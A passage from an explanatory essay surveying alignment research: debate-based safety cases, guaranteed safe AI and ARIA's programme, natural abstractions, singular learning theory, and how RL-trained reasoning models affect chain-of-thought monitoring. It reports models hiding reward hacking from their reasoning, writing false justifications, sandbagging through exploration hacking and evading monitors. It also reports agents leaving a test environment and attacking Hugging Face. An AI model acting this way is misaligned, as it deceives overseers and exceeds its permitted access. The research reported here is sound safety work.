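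They write that no one can yet make a strong alignment argument from the case. The largest gap concerns *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying some well-rewarded strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. A model that did this would stop improving and look as though it had reached the best possible play. They list several ideas for detecting it, including ARC's heuristic explanations, but none is known to work. They also have only weak evidence that ordinary training finds the best play, and a placeholder instead of evidence that real research questions are stable.

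Human judges are another weak point. Their random mistakes should cancel out over a long training run, but a bias that always favours the same kind of claim would teach the agent to exploit it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses experimental prompts in which one plan fixes the facts and conclusion of each speech and another controls its style, which can separate the effect of presentation from that of evidence. Buhl and colleagues hope that AI research involves fewer moral and emotional biases than other subjects, though they expect reasoning errors to remain.

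Debate may also work badly for some true claims. A good researcher's sense of which experiment to try next comes from having seen many cases, and may not break down into subclaims. A dishonest debater could also use one word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the last part would miss it. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination.

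Existing experiments don't settle these questions. Buhl and colleagues report that debate made judgements more accurate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but not on tasks where the judge had nearly as much information. Most of the experiments used simple debates, without many levels of subclaims.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Debate is meant to shape a model's behaviour through training. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, would accept a system trained in any way, even one nobody can interpret, if something outside it can check what it does. Like ARC, they doubt that tests alone can give high confidence that a system is safe. They compare AI today with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before engineers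 had a better theory of why bridges stand.

The Safeguarded AI proposal has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right.

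Self-driving cars are one of the applications they mention, and an example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. An AI drives at 20 metres per second behind another car travelling at the same speed. In the world model, the AI's car takes half a second to react and can slow by at least 6 metres per second every second, while the car ahead may brake at any rate up to 8. The specification is that the cars never touch. In the worst case, the car ahead stops within 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres and the AI's car needs 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6), or about 43.3 metres, so the gap must be more than about 18.3 metres. The verifier can therefore approve a plan that keeps a gap of 19 metres and reject one that keeps 15, without any information about how the AI chose the plan.

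The proof covers only the rates of braking in the model. If the car ahead hits a wall and stops at once, a gap of 19 metres is too small. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for such errors by bounding how often they occur. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe in the model is still safe over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the car makes ten decisions a second, this lower bound falls to about 37 per cent after 28 hours of driving. The car may be much safer than that, since many errors in the model would be harmless, but the proof does not show this.

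### Can anyone write the world model?

Engineers can at least list what matters for a car on a motorway, but critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone could do the same for a system that talks to people, runs a business or does research. Dalrymple and colleagues use a chatbot to show how hard the specification can be. To prove that it never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens when people act on the advice. The developer could instead require only that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read the beliefs of a neural network. ARC has struggled with much the same problem in its work on eliciting latent knowledge.

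Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection in three ways. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. An AI that is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, which implies that accurate models are possible. And every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, so a formal model only makes them explicit.

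Openly stated assumptions are easier to criticise, which is an advantage over a test whose assumptions nobody has written down. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker, because such an AI might hold its accurate model in billions of weights that no person can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both accurate and interpretable, and propose to model people by the set of things they might do, as with the braking car. For the chatbot, a set that includes everything a reader might do with a piece of advice would rule out almost every answer, but the proof doesn't cover anything the set leaves out.

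Other researchers hope to learn world models from data in a form that a program can still analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods that measure how far a learned model departs from the environment it simplifies. Such a measurement would provide the ε in the formula above, at least for environments similar to those where it was made. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and warns that accurate prediction alone does not make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through the system's observations, its memory or the way it carries out a plan, and later updates can preserve them.

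### ARIA's change of plan

Dalrymple was at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, whose Safeguarded AI programme set out to build this kind of system. Its first technical area was meant to produce mathematical tools, and its second to develop a general-purpose version of the approach. In an interview published in November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped choosing a team for the second area. It widened the first area from tools for controlling physical machinery to tools for checking software, hardware and other systems. ARIA's *Funded projects* page now lists the second area as cancelled.

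ARIA's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* (May 2026), describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce formally verified work, meaning work with a machine-checked proof. As an example of what agents can do, it mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific toolkit that would have taken a human engineer two to 17 weeks. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and was inviting applications until 1 July 2026, so it is too early to judge the tools.

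ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI, not to any failure of world models. Still, the main objection has less force against the new work. The rules of a programming language define exactly what a program does, so a verifier needs no model of human behaviour to show that a piece of code never reads outside its own memory, though someone still has to choose the right property to prove. The change also fits the belief hypothesis, since ARIA made it when its view of AI capabilities changed.

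### What each proof leaves to experiment

| | What it proves | What it assumes | What remains to be measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate game | Perfect play gives a limited judge the right answer to any PSPACE problem | Both debaters have unlimited computing power | Whether lying is harder than refuting lies for real models and judges |
| Doubly-efficient debate | An honest debater with limited computing power beats any opponent | A person could check the whole written argument, and small changes in judgement have limited effects | How often models can write such arguments, and how many human ratings the method needs |
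| Prover-estimator debate | At the best play, the model is right on nearly all questions | The model can answer the subclaims, and has a stable argument | Whether training reaches the best play, and how common stable arguments are |
| AISI's safety case | No complete result yet; a theorem would support one of its four claims | Low stakes, continued training and judges without serious bias | Exploration hacking, the error rate, and how many bad actions sabotage takes |
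| Guaranteed safe AI | The system meets its specification in every situation that the world model allows | The model covers all relevant effects, and the specification captures the harm | How often the model is wrong, and whether approved actions still do harm |

Doubly-efficient debate comes closest to a worst-case standard over inputs. The honest side has the advantage on every question that meets the assumptions, against every possible opponent. When human judgement varies, the proof guarantees the honest side only a 60 per cent chance of winning a single debate, but repeating the debate and taking the majority result can bring this as close to 100 per cent as the developer likes.

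Prover-estimator debate gives a worst-case guarantee against dishonest strategies, since Bob can counter any of them, but only an average-case guarantee over the questions the developer draws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they do not prove the judge right on every question, and they think an average-case analysis is probably unavoidable. UK AISI's safety case has the same limit. In *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, AISI notes that continued training bounds only the average error, so single mistakes could still occur. It therefore lists worst-case robustness as a separate problem and asks whether developers could restrict what a system can do in the few cases where it goes wrong.

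Guaranteed safe AI requires safety for the worst-case inputs within the world model, which for the car means every way the driver ahead might brake. It does not cover worst-case assumptions, because a valid proof can be irrelevant if the world model is wrong. AISI's safety case covers them only in part. It treats every remaining error as caused by a hostile system, but it also needs proof that the system did not hold back during training, which a hostile system might do.

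## Natural abstractions: a foundational programme with testable claims

Debate theorists prove results about systems that contain current models, so their work is both prosaic and mathematical. John Wentworth's programme on natural abstractions is foundational because it concerns how any mind forms concepts, whatever its architecture. But researchers can test parts of its central hypothesis on trained neural networks.

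An abstraction is a summary that throws away most of the detail and keeps what is useful for prediction. An engineer can predict nearly everything a computer chip does by tracking the voltages and ignoring the electrons. According to *Natural Abstraction*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth posts much of his work, the hypothesis is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than the system itself, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but it can ignore the cat's individual hairs, because noise drowns out their effects before they reach the mouse. An animal with different aims would track the same things about the cat.

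Gases provide the clearest example. Suppose someone measures a box of gas and wants to predict the velocity of one particle much later. Collisions magnify every small measurement error, so anyone without near-perfect knowledge can do no better than a probability distribution that depends on the gas's average energy. A superintelligence would need the concept of energy as much as a physicist does. Proponents hope that "tree" and "window" are a little like energy in this respect.

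If so, advanced AI systems would contain simple representations of many human concepts, and developers might align a system by directing it at the right ones. If not, they would first have to get human concepts into the system. Much prosaic work already assumes an answer to this question. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists "a fundamentally humanish ontology is learned" among the assumptions behind iterative alignment. An ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to divide up the world.

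*Natural Abstractions*, a long review by Erik, Leon and Lawrence from March 2023, quotes Wentworth calling the hypothesis "mainly an empirical claim". It separates two ideas that people tend to conflate. The universality hypothesis is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system carry. For example, any small patch of a turning gear reveals how fast the whole gear turns, but no distant patch reveals the velocity of one particular atom.

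The universality hypothesis contains several claims that could fail separately. Minds might all use the same small set of information but divide it into different concepts, so that one tracks a gear's speed and temperature separately while another tracks weighted mixtures of the two. Or there might be a common set of distinct concepts, with each mind learning a different part of it. An AI would then have concepts that people could learn but had never needed, much as someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept until it snows.

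### Two conditions for a natural latent

The mathematical side of the programme concerns latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain what it observes without observing them directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider observations that come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
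- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The unknown bias of a coin comes close to meeting both conditions, mediation and redundancy. Suppose someone flips the coin 2,000 times and divides the flips into two batches of 1,000. If the first batch contains 620 heads, an observer who doesn't know the bias will expect about 620 in the second. An observer who already knows the coin lands heads 62 per cent of the time learns nothing about the second batch from the first, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only roughly, because the standard error of the estimate from one batch is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000), or about 0.015, so either batch gives the bias only to within about three percentage points. Rounding the bias to the nearest ten points would make it easier to recover from one batch, but the rounded figure would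 leave out some of the information the batches carry about each other.

How the observer divides the data also matters. If each flip counts as a separate part, redundancy fails badly, because a single flip gives almost no information about the bias.

Many sets of observations have no interesting natural latent. An exact one exists only if both parts of the observations determine some shared quantity and are independent given its value. Wentworth and Lorell expect approximate natural latents to be the useful kind. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. Any sizeable region gives nearly the same temperature, and once that is known, the motions of particles in one region reveal almost nothing about those in a distant one.

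### Translation between two minds

Two models can make identical predictions and still have different internal structures, a problem W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell study it using two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent must satisfy mediation, which means it fully accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants to be sure that her latent, A, is a function of Bob's latent, B, whichever latent Bob uses.

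She can be sure if and only if A is a natural latent. In the exact case, the proof that a natural latent is enough takes four steps:

1. Redundancy means that A = f₁(X₁) and also A = f₂(X₂).
2. Given B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. But both of these are A, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value.
4. So once B is known, only one value of A is possible, which makes A a function of B.

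The converse relies on two unhelpful latents that Bob is free to choose. He could use X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known, or he could use X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so she must be able to compute A from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once the mediating latent is known. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty that remains about the other latent after seeing only one part. The uncertainty that remains about that latent once the mediating one is known is then at most

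ε_med + 2ε_red.

They work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The mediating latent is the bias, so ε_med is zero. The other latent is the median of the first batch of 1,000 flips, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. The median does not satisfy mediation, because coins with very different biases can have the same median, but the bound requires it to satisfy only redundancy. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always guess the median, and is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, nearly all of it from coins close to 50-50. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is conservative but useful.

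The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree only about these two parts of the world and on how to divide the observations into parts, so it can still apply if one of them is a far more capable AI that predicts other things better. The theorem does not show that either agent will use a natural latent, but Wentworth and Lorell argue for this informally. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity to pass information along has a reason to use it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so it suits a system that has to keep working when some of its inputs fail.

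Some of the programme's mathematics has turned out to be wrong. Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser definition, in which neither part has to determine the latent's value. Temperature, for example, affects both whether a mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples. An observer may be able to infer much the same thing about the temperature from either sign, but not its exact value. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that whenever a latent of this looser kind exists, a strict one exists with a comparable error. In October 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that one of the results used in the proof was wrong. Lorell (2025) then proved a version of that result with a different measure of error. The translation theorem doesn't depend on the faulty result, but the link between the two kinds of latent matters for experiments. The looser kind is easier to find in data,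 because a researcher can search for three variables such that knowing any one makes the other two independent.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* entry estimates that one to ten people work on the programme full-time and says it targets the worst case. The worst-case label fits the theorem, which covers every latent Bob could use, though the universality hypothesis is only about most minds.

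### Evidence from brains and networks

Children learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every way of dividing up the world. The evidence from other animals is more mixed. Species from fruit flies to macaques have neurons that respond only to edges at a particular angle, but some arrangements of those neurons, such as the pinwheel patterns in the visual cortex, occur only in some species.

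Networks trained separately to recognise images often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order, and language models of very different sizes develop parts that continue repeated patterns. Erik and colleagues also mention that AlphaZero acquired concepts that human chess players use. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations, citing later evidence that includes the successful merging of separate networks into one and a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues on the "Platonic representation hypothesis".

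Other results count against a strong version of the claim. A 2015 paper measuring convergence found that some features appeared in one network but not in another. In 2019 McCoy, Min and Linzen found that separate training runs of BERT, an early language model, generalised differently on later tasks. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups, such as rotations. The networks learned different representations, and in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

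Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence for natural abstractions than it may seem. Most networks learn from text and images that people made and chose, which could explain why they share human concepts. AlphaZero is stronger evidence because it trained without human games, although people designed the games it played.

A reader of the 2023 review pointed out another difficulty. Whenever two systems don't share a concept, a defender can reply that the hypothesis was only about most systems. Breaking the hypothesis into smaller claims partly solves this. The group experiment contradicts the claim that similar networks always learn the same concepts, but it is compatible with the claim that each network learns some concepts from a common set.

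### Criticisms and replies

In 2021, Wentworth announced a plan to test the hypothesis with tools the theory was supposed to provide. Almost two years later, Erik and colleagues found that there had been no major experiments, while ordinary interpretability research, which examines the internals of trained networks, was already making progress on the question. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. He was still working out the details where it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing.

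The reviewers also pointed out that information theory ignores how hard information is to use. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so a scrambled message can contain all the information in the original and still be useless to a reader. Wentworth agreed, and said this was his main focus. The 2025 theorem shows that Alice's concept is a function of Bob's, but not that anyone could compute that function. For a developer trying to read an AI's concepts, computing it may be the hardest part.

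Another objection is that whether information counts as redundant depends on how a system is divided into parts. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of either one reveals which side both are on, so that information is redundant. A physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass then reveals the side, and the redundancy disappears. Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, which gives minds a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, and that nobody's senses mix together distant patches of space. One reviewer was not convinced, because the centre of mass is a reasonable way to describe a large group of particles.

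The most damaging criticism in 2023 was that the theorems applied only at infinity. The telephone theorem, an early example, covers a chain in which each part influences only the next. The information that later parts carry about the start can only fall, and can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Whatever survives in the long run must then pass down the chain without loss. But the concepts people care about belong to the middle distance, which the theorem doesn't cover. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but is lost to noise long before it reaches another galaxy. A critic who had pursued the same idea at MIRI examined a related theorem and found that it needed infinitely many variables, so it didn't apply to windows, of which there are only finitely many. He liked the general idea but thought that Wentworth had oversold his technical results.

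Wentworth accepted the point about infinity, and later said that the finite case was harder than he had expected. He also withdrew an earlier statement that theory had "basically proven" that distant summaries are small. The 2025 paper largely answers the criticism about infinity, since its theorem needs only two observations and has explicit error bounds. It does not prove that the summaries are small, or that natural latents exist for things like windows.

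The dispute is about the state of a theory and how best to test it, and loyalty to a camp explains little of it. Wentworth conceded much of the reviewers' technical case, and one reviewer later wrote that they had hardly seemed to disagree, except that Wentworth's writing was far more optimistic. The reviewers do not belong neatly to one side. Leon Lang, who wrote most of the review's mathematics, co-wrote a theoretical paper on causality between levels of abstraction that the Shallow Review lists among the programme's outputs. The 2025 survey lists Erik Jenner under Google DeepMind's safety work.

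### How "prosaic" came to mean "empirical"

AISafety.info's introductory article *What is prosaic alignment?* says that prosaic researchers' work is "often relatively concrete and empirical" because they assume present techniques will scale to AGI, and so can try proposals on existing systems. That inference is sound, but confusion begins when people drop "often" and treat "prosaic" as the name of a method instead of an assumption about future AI. "Foundational" then comes to mean all other work, which people take to be mathematics. The qualification matters because the article's own examples of prosaic work include debate and iterated amplification, which both owe much of their development to theory.

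Singular learning theory is mathematics about models like current ones. Sumio Watanabe developed it for models, neural networks among them, in which many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which is lower when more of the nearby settings work almost as well. In simplified form, the theory gives each possible solution a score of

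n × L + λ × ln n,

where n is the number of training examples and L is the solution's average error. Solutions with lower scores are more probable. Suppose a complicated solution has an error 0.01 lower than a simple one and a learning coefficient 10 higher. The complicated solution wins only when 0.01 × n exceeds 10 × ln n, which takes about 9,100 examples. Below that number the model should favour the simple solution, and above it the complicated one, so a small change in the amount of data can produce a sudden change in what the model learns.

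UK AISI wants researchers to investigate whether learning coefficients could reveal such changes during the training of real models and predict when a model becomes more or less honest. The theory describes an idealised form of learning, and gradient descent may behave differently, but anyone can estimate the coefficient for an actual network and check. In the same agenda, UK AISI asks for guarantees about agents that could run on real hardware, to replace theorems about idealised reasoners that no computer could implement.

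Steven Byrnes studies how to make an AI safe if it learns in something like the way the human brain does. His work isn't prosaic, because he doubts that scaled-up language models will lead to AGI. It isn't strictly foundational either, because he assumes a particular kind of architecture, though not the current one. One of his main questions is how innate drives lead people to care about each other, and whether developers could build a reward signal that did the same for an AI. He draws mainly on neuroscience and uses few theorems. He has also criticised the natural abstractions programme for neglecting what he considers the most important obstacles to alignment, so researchers who reject the prosaic assumption don't form a single school.

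| Work | Systems it concerns | Main method | The equation it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Models like current neural networks | Mathematics, with measurements on trained networks | Prosaic means empirical |
| Tests of whether networks learn the same concepts | Any mind, with trained networks as samples | Experiment | Foundational means mathematical |
| Byrnes's brain-like AI | Future systems that learn as brains do | Neuroscience and informal argument | Research that is not prosaic must be mathematical |

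## Reasoning models and large-scale RL as a test of the prosaic assumption

In 2016 Christiano's example of prosaic AGI was a company that runs itself and learns by RL to maximise profit. For several years afterwards, the most capable systems were language models that had learned mainly by imitating text, and most people who called their work prosaic studied those. Since 2024 developers have added large amounts of RL to this training, so the systems of 2025 and 2026 may no longer be the kind that prosaic researchers were relying on.

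Besides Christiano's premise that no new idea about intelligence would be needed, many prosaic researchers have relied on other beliefs:

- People can judge what a system produces and, if necessary, how it got there.
- Most of a model's character comes from imitating human writing.
- Experiments on present models are informative about later ones.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* has a similar list for iterative alignment, which includes the assumption, qualified with a "maybe", that a model's "thoughts are translucent".

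### How developers train a reasoning model

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024. According to Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, who is the company's chief scientist, its researchers saw the first convincing results in mid-2023. The basic procedure is simple:

1. The developer gives a pretrained model a problem with a checkable answer, for example to write a program that must pass certain tests.
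2. The model writes several attempts, each with its own long reasoning and a final answer.
3. The computer scores the final answers.
4. The developer adjusts the weights so that successful attempts become more likely and failed ones less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are marked right. Those two score 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. In the simplest version of the method, the adjustment is proportional to each attempt's score minus the average, which is +0.75 for the two marked right and −0.25 for the rest. It applies to every word of an attempt, whether or not that word helped. If one of the two successes used a trick to pass the tests without solving the problem, training strengthens the trick as much as the real solution.

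| | Tuning on human feedback | RL on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | A model that predicts which answers people prefer | A check on the result |
| What the reward covers | Usually a single reply | A whole task, which may take many actions |
| Intermediate reasoning | Little or none | Long and written out |
| Typical way to cheat | Telling people what they want to hear | Passing the check without doing the task |

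Developers combine the two. Pachocki writes that another AI usually grades a model's actions against a written specification while the model learns to reach its goals. But OpenAI tries not to grade the reasoning. If training rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its written reasoning, where people can read it.

### Whether this took a new idea

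Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling. He describes AI as mainly the product of one simple optimisation step repeated with an enormous amount of computing power. OpenAI has based its strategy on scaling since about 2017, so he has reason to see it this way. Still, developers were already using RL on neural networks when Christiano wrote, and the procedure above needs little besides a pretrained model and a checker.

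A change in architecture has caused more alarm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses a technique called recurrent depth, or looping. An ordinary transformer passes information through its layers once and then writes a token, while a looped one passes it through some of them again first. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses its 100 layers twice, which might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers and need less memory. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones while using 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

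Looping makes models cheaper to run, and researchers developed it without a theory of intelligence, so these systems meet Christiano's condition for prosaic AI. But looping can reduce how much of a model's reasoning people can read.

### Reading the reasoning

Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment methods, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that it should be fairly easy to oversee a system less capable than its overseers, because a person can read the record of what it did and determine whether something went wrong. In late 2025 he thought that people could still oversee current models this way. Some records were so long that reviewers needed help from another model, but people could understand everything in them.

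Written reasoning is a large part of what makes this possible. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) recalled that ten years earlier researchers had expected agents to reason in long, unreadable lists of numbers. Language models turned out differently because of a limit in their design. A transformer with 100 layers can do at most 100 steps in sequence before it writes a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, each can build on the last, for up to 100,000 steps in sequence. But the result has to pass through the text at least once every 100 steps, so a hard enough problem forces the model to write down some of its work. Using each layer twice raises the limit only modestly, to 200 steps, but using each layer fifty times would allow 5,000 steps between tokens.

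Pachocki has said that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, the OpenAI model from 2023. Several critics accept that Astra may be fairly legible but worry about later models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and answers alone. But the reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer. In April 2025 experiments described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet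 mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers. However, omitting a hint does not always make the rest of the reasoning false. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test were faithful by other measures.

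Developers could respond by penalising reasoning that reveals cheating. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned that this risks teaching models to conceal it, and Google has since measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the result from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. As Google trained on the reasoning, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The comparison is good evidence that the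 pressure on the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less often, although it comes from one small run.

### Astra's reasoning

OpenAI's rule against training on the reasoning has not been enough to keep it readable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

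OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two findings are hard to separate, because if reviewers flag misbehaviour partly based on what a model writes, a model that writes less incriminating text would draw fewer flags even if it acted no better. But Astra also did better on tests of whether it stays within its authorised scope, which depend more on what it does.

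Researchers measure a model's control over its reasoning by telling it how to write that reasoning and counting how often it complies. Sol complied 16.1 per cent of the time and Astra 60.9 per cent, according to the trade site Forkast. Astra also needs to write less. In one independent test mentioned by Understanding AI, its odds of completing a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable succeeded 20 per cent of the time (odds of 0.25), Astra would succeed about 68 per cent of the time (odds of 2.15).

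Looping may explain part of this, but Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for other reasons too. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which also puts some pressure on the reasoning. Better pretraining also lets models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) also predicts that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up, and reports that RL and training on text written by other models can both increase models' control over their reasoning. The researchers call their measures imperfect, and Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

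OpenAI had found earlier that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, so a company that serves millions of requests also has a financial reason to choose the larger one.

Some of the loss may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for how informative it is about the model's output. The method uses no monitor, so it does not teach the model what a monitor detects. They tested it on three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, one by compressing its reasoning, one by training it against a monitor and one by training it on specially written documents. Monitoring improved in all three cases. The method may help less with a model that conceals its aims, because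 reasoning can be informative about an answer without revealing why the model gives it.

More text does not always help a monitor either. In a simulation by UK AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. According to Exame, it missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records or explain the result. AISI suggests that models from the same family may share blind spots. A plausible justification in the reasoning might also lead a monitor to overlook an act it would otherwise have flagged.

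By late 2026, people could still learn a good deal from models' written reasoning, but the companies that relied on it expected to learn less from each new generation.

### What models still owe to human writing

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, offers an explanation of why people have been right, up to a point, to trust friendly chatbots. He points out that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. A model that sees people write a certain letter in a certain context learns to write it there too, without needing a desire to imitate anyone. If people in the text are mostly decent to each other, the model will tend to be decent too.

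Byrnes imagines an agent that learns from reward watching a man stand in a queue and get ice cream. The agent learns that queues lead to ice cream, which gives it a reason to queue only if it already wants ice cream. Most people also want to fit in, because of innate drives that Byrnes studies, and nobody knows how to write equivalent drives for a machine. In 2025 he thought language models still got most of their ability from pretraining, but that callous behaviour had begun to appear in small but growing amounts as RL contributed more.

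Anthropic provided a clear example in November 2025. As Hubinger describes it, the company found that reward hacking in its real RL environments could lead a model to become seriously misaligned more generally, without any other training towards misalignment. A partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for the mild misbehaviour during training, so that the model has less reason to treat a shortcut as a sign that it should misbehave in general. The simplest explanation for why this works is that the model has absorbed a human association between cheating and other bad conduct. If so, the result shows that RL can corrupt a model's character and that much of that character still comes from people.

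Hubinger calls these characters personas. He thinks that small amounts of RL mostly bring out a persona that already exists in the pretrained model, and that the bad ones so far have been easy to catch. They wrote out their misaligned reasoning, hid it badly, and misbehaved in scenarios that researchers invented. He expects this to change as models improve, because a weak model can play a villain from science fiction but cannot convincingly play a real superintelligence that hides its aims. A stronger model can, so training might begin to favour that persona. His argument was a forecast, but monitoring has declined since then, which removes some of the reassurance that bad personas are easy to catch.

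Pachocki sees a related weakness in methods that rely on pretraining. A model may start with thoughts that sound aligned but, with enough training on very hard objectives, learn to distort them to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks recent security incidents involving another company's model probably included an example of this. He considers the other main method, rewarding good conduct during RL, "very effective in the average case" but brittle in situations the training did not cover.

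His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test would be scored. This is close to large-scale reward hacking. Pachocki notes that the agents did not try to manipulate people but crossed other limits that they should have inferred from their training. Investigators reconstructed much of the episode by reading the agents' reasoning.

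OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026), the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than a live case from September, because OpenAI built the system after it knew what had happened. In the September case, a model reached the internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

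### Tests that models recognise

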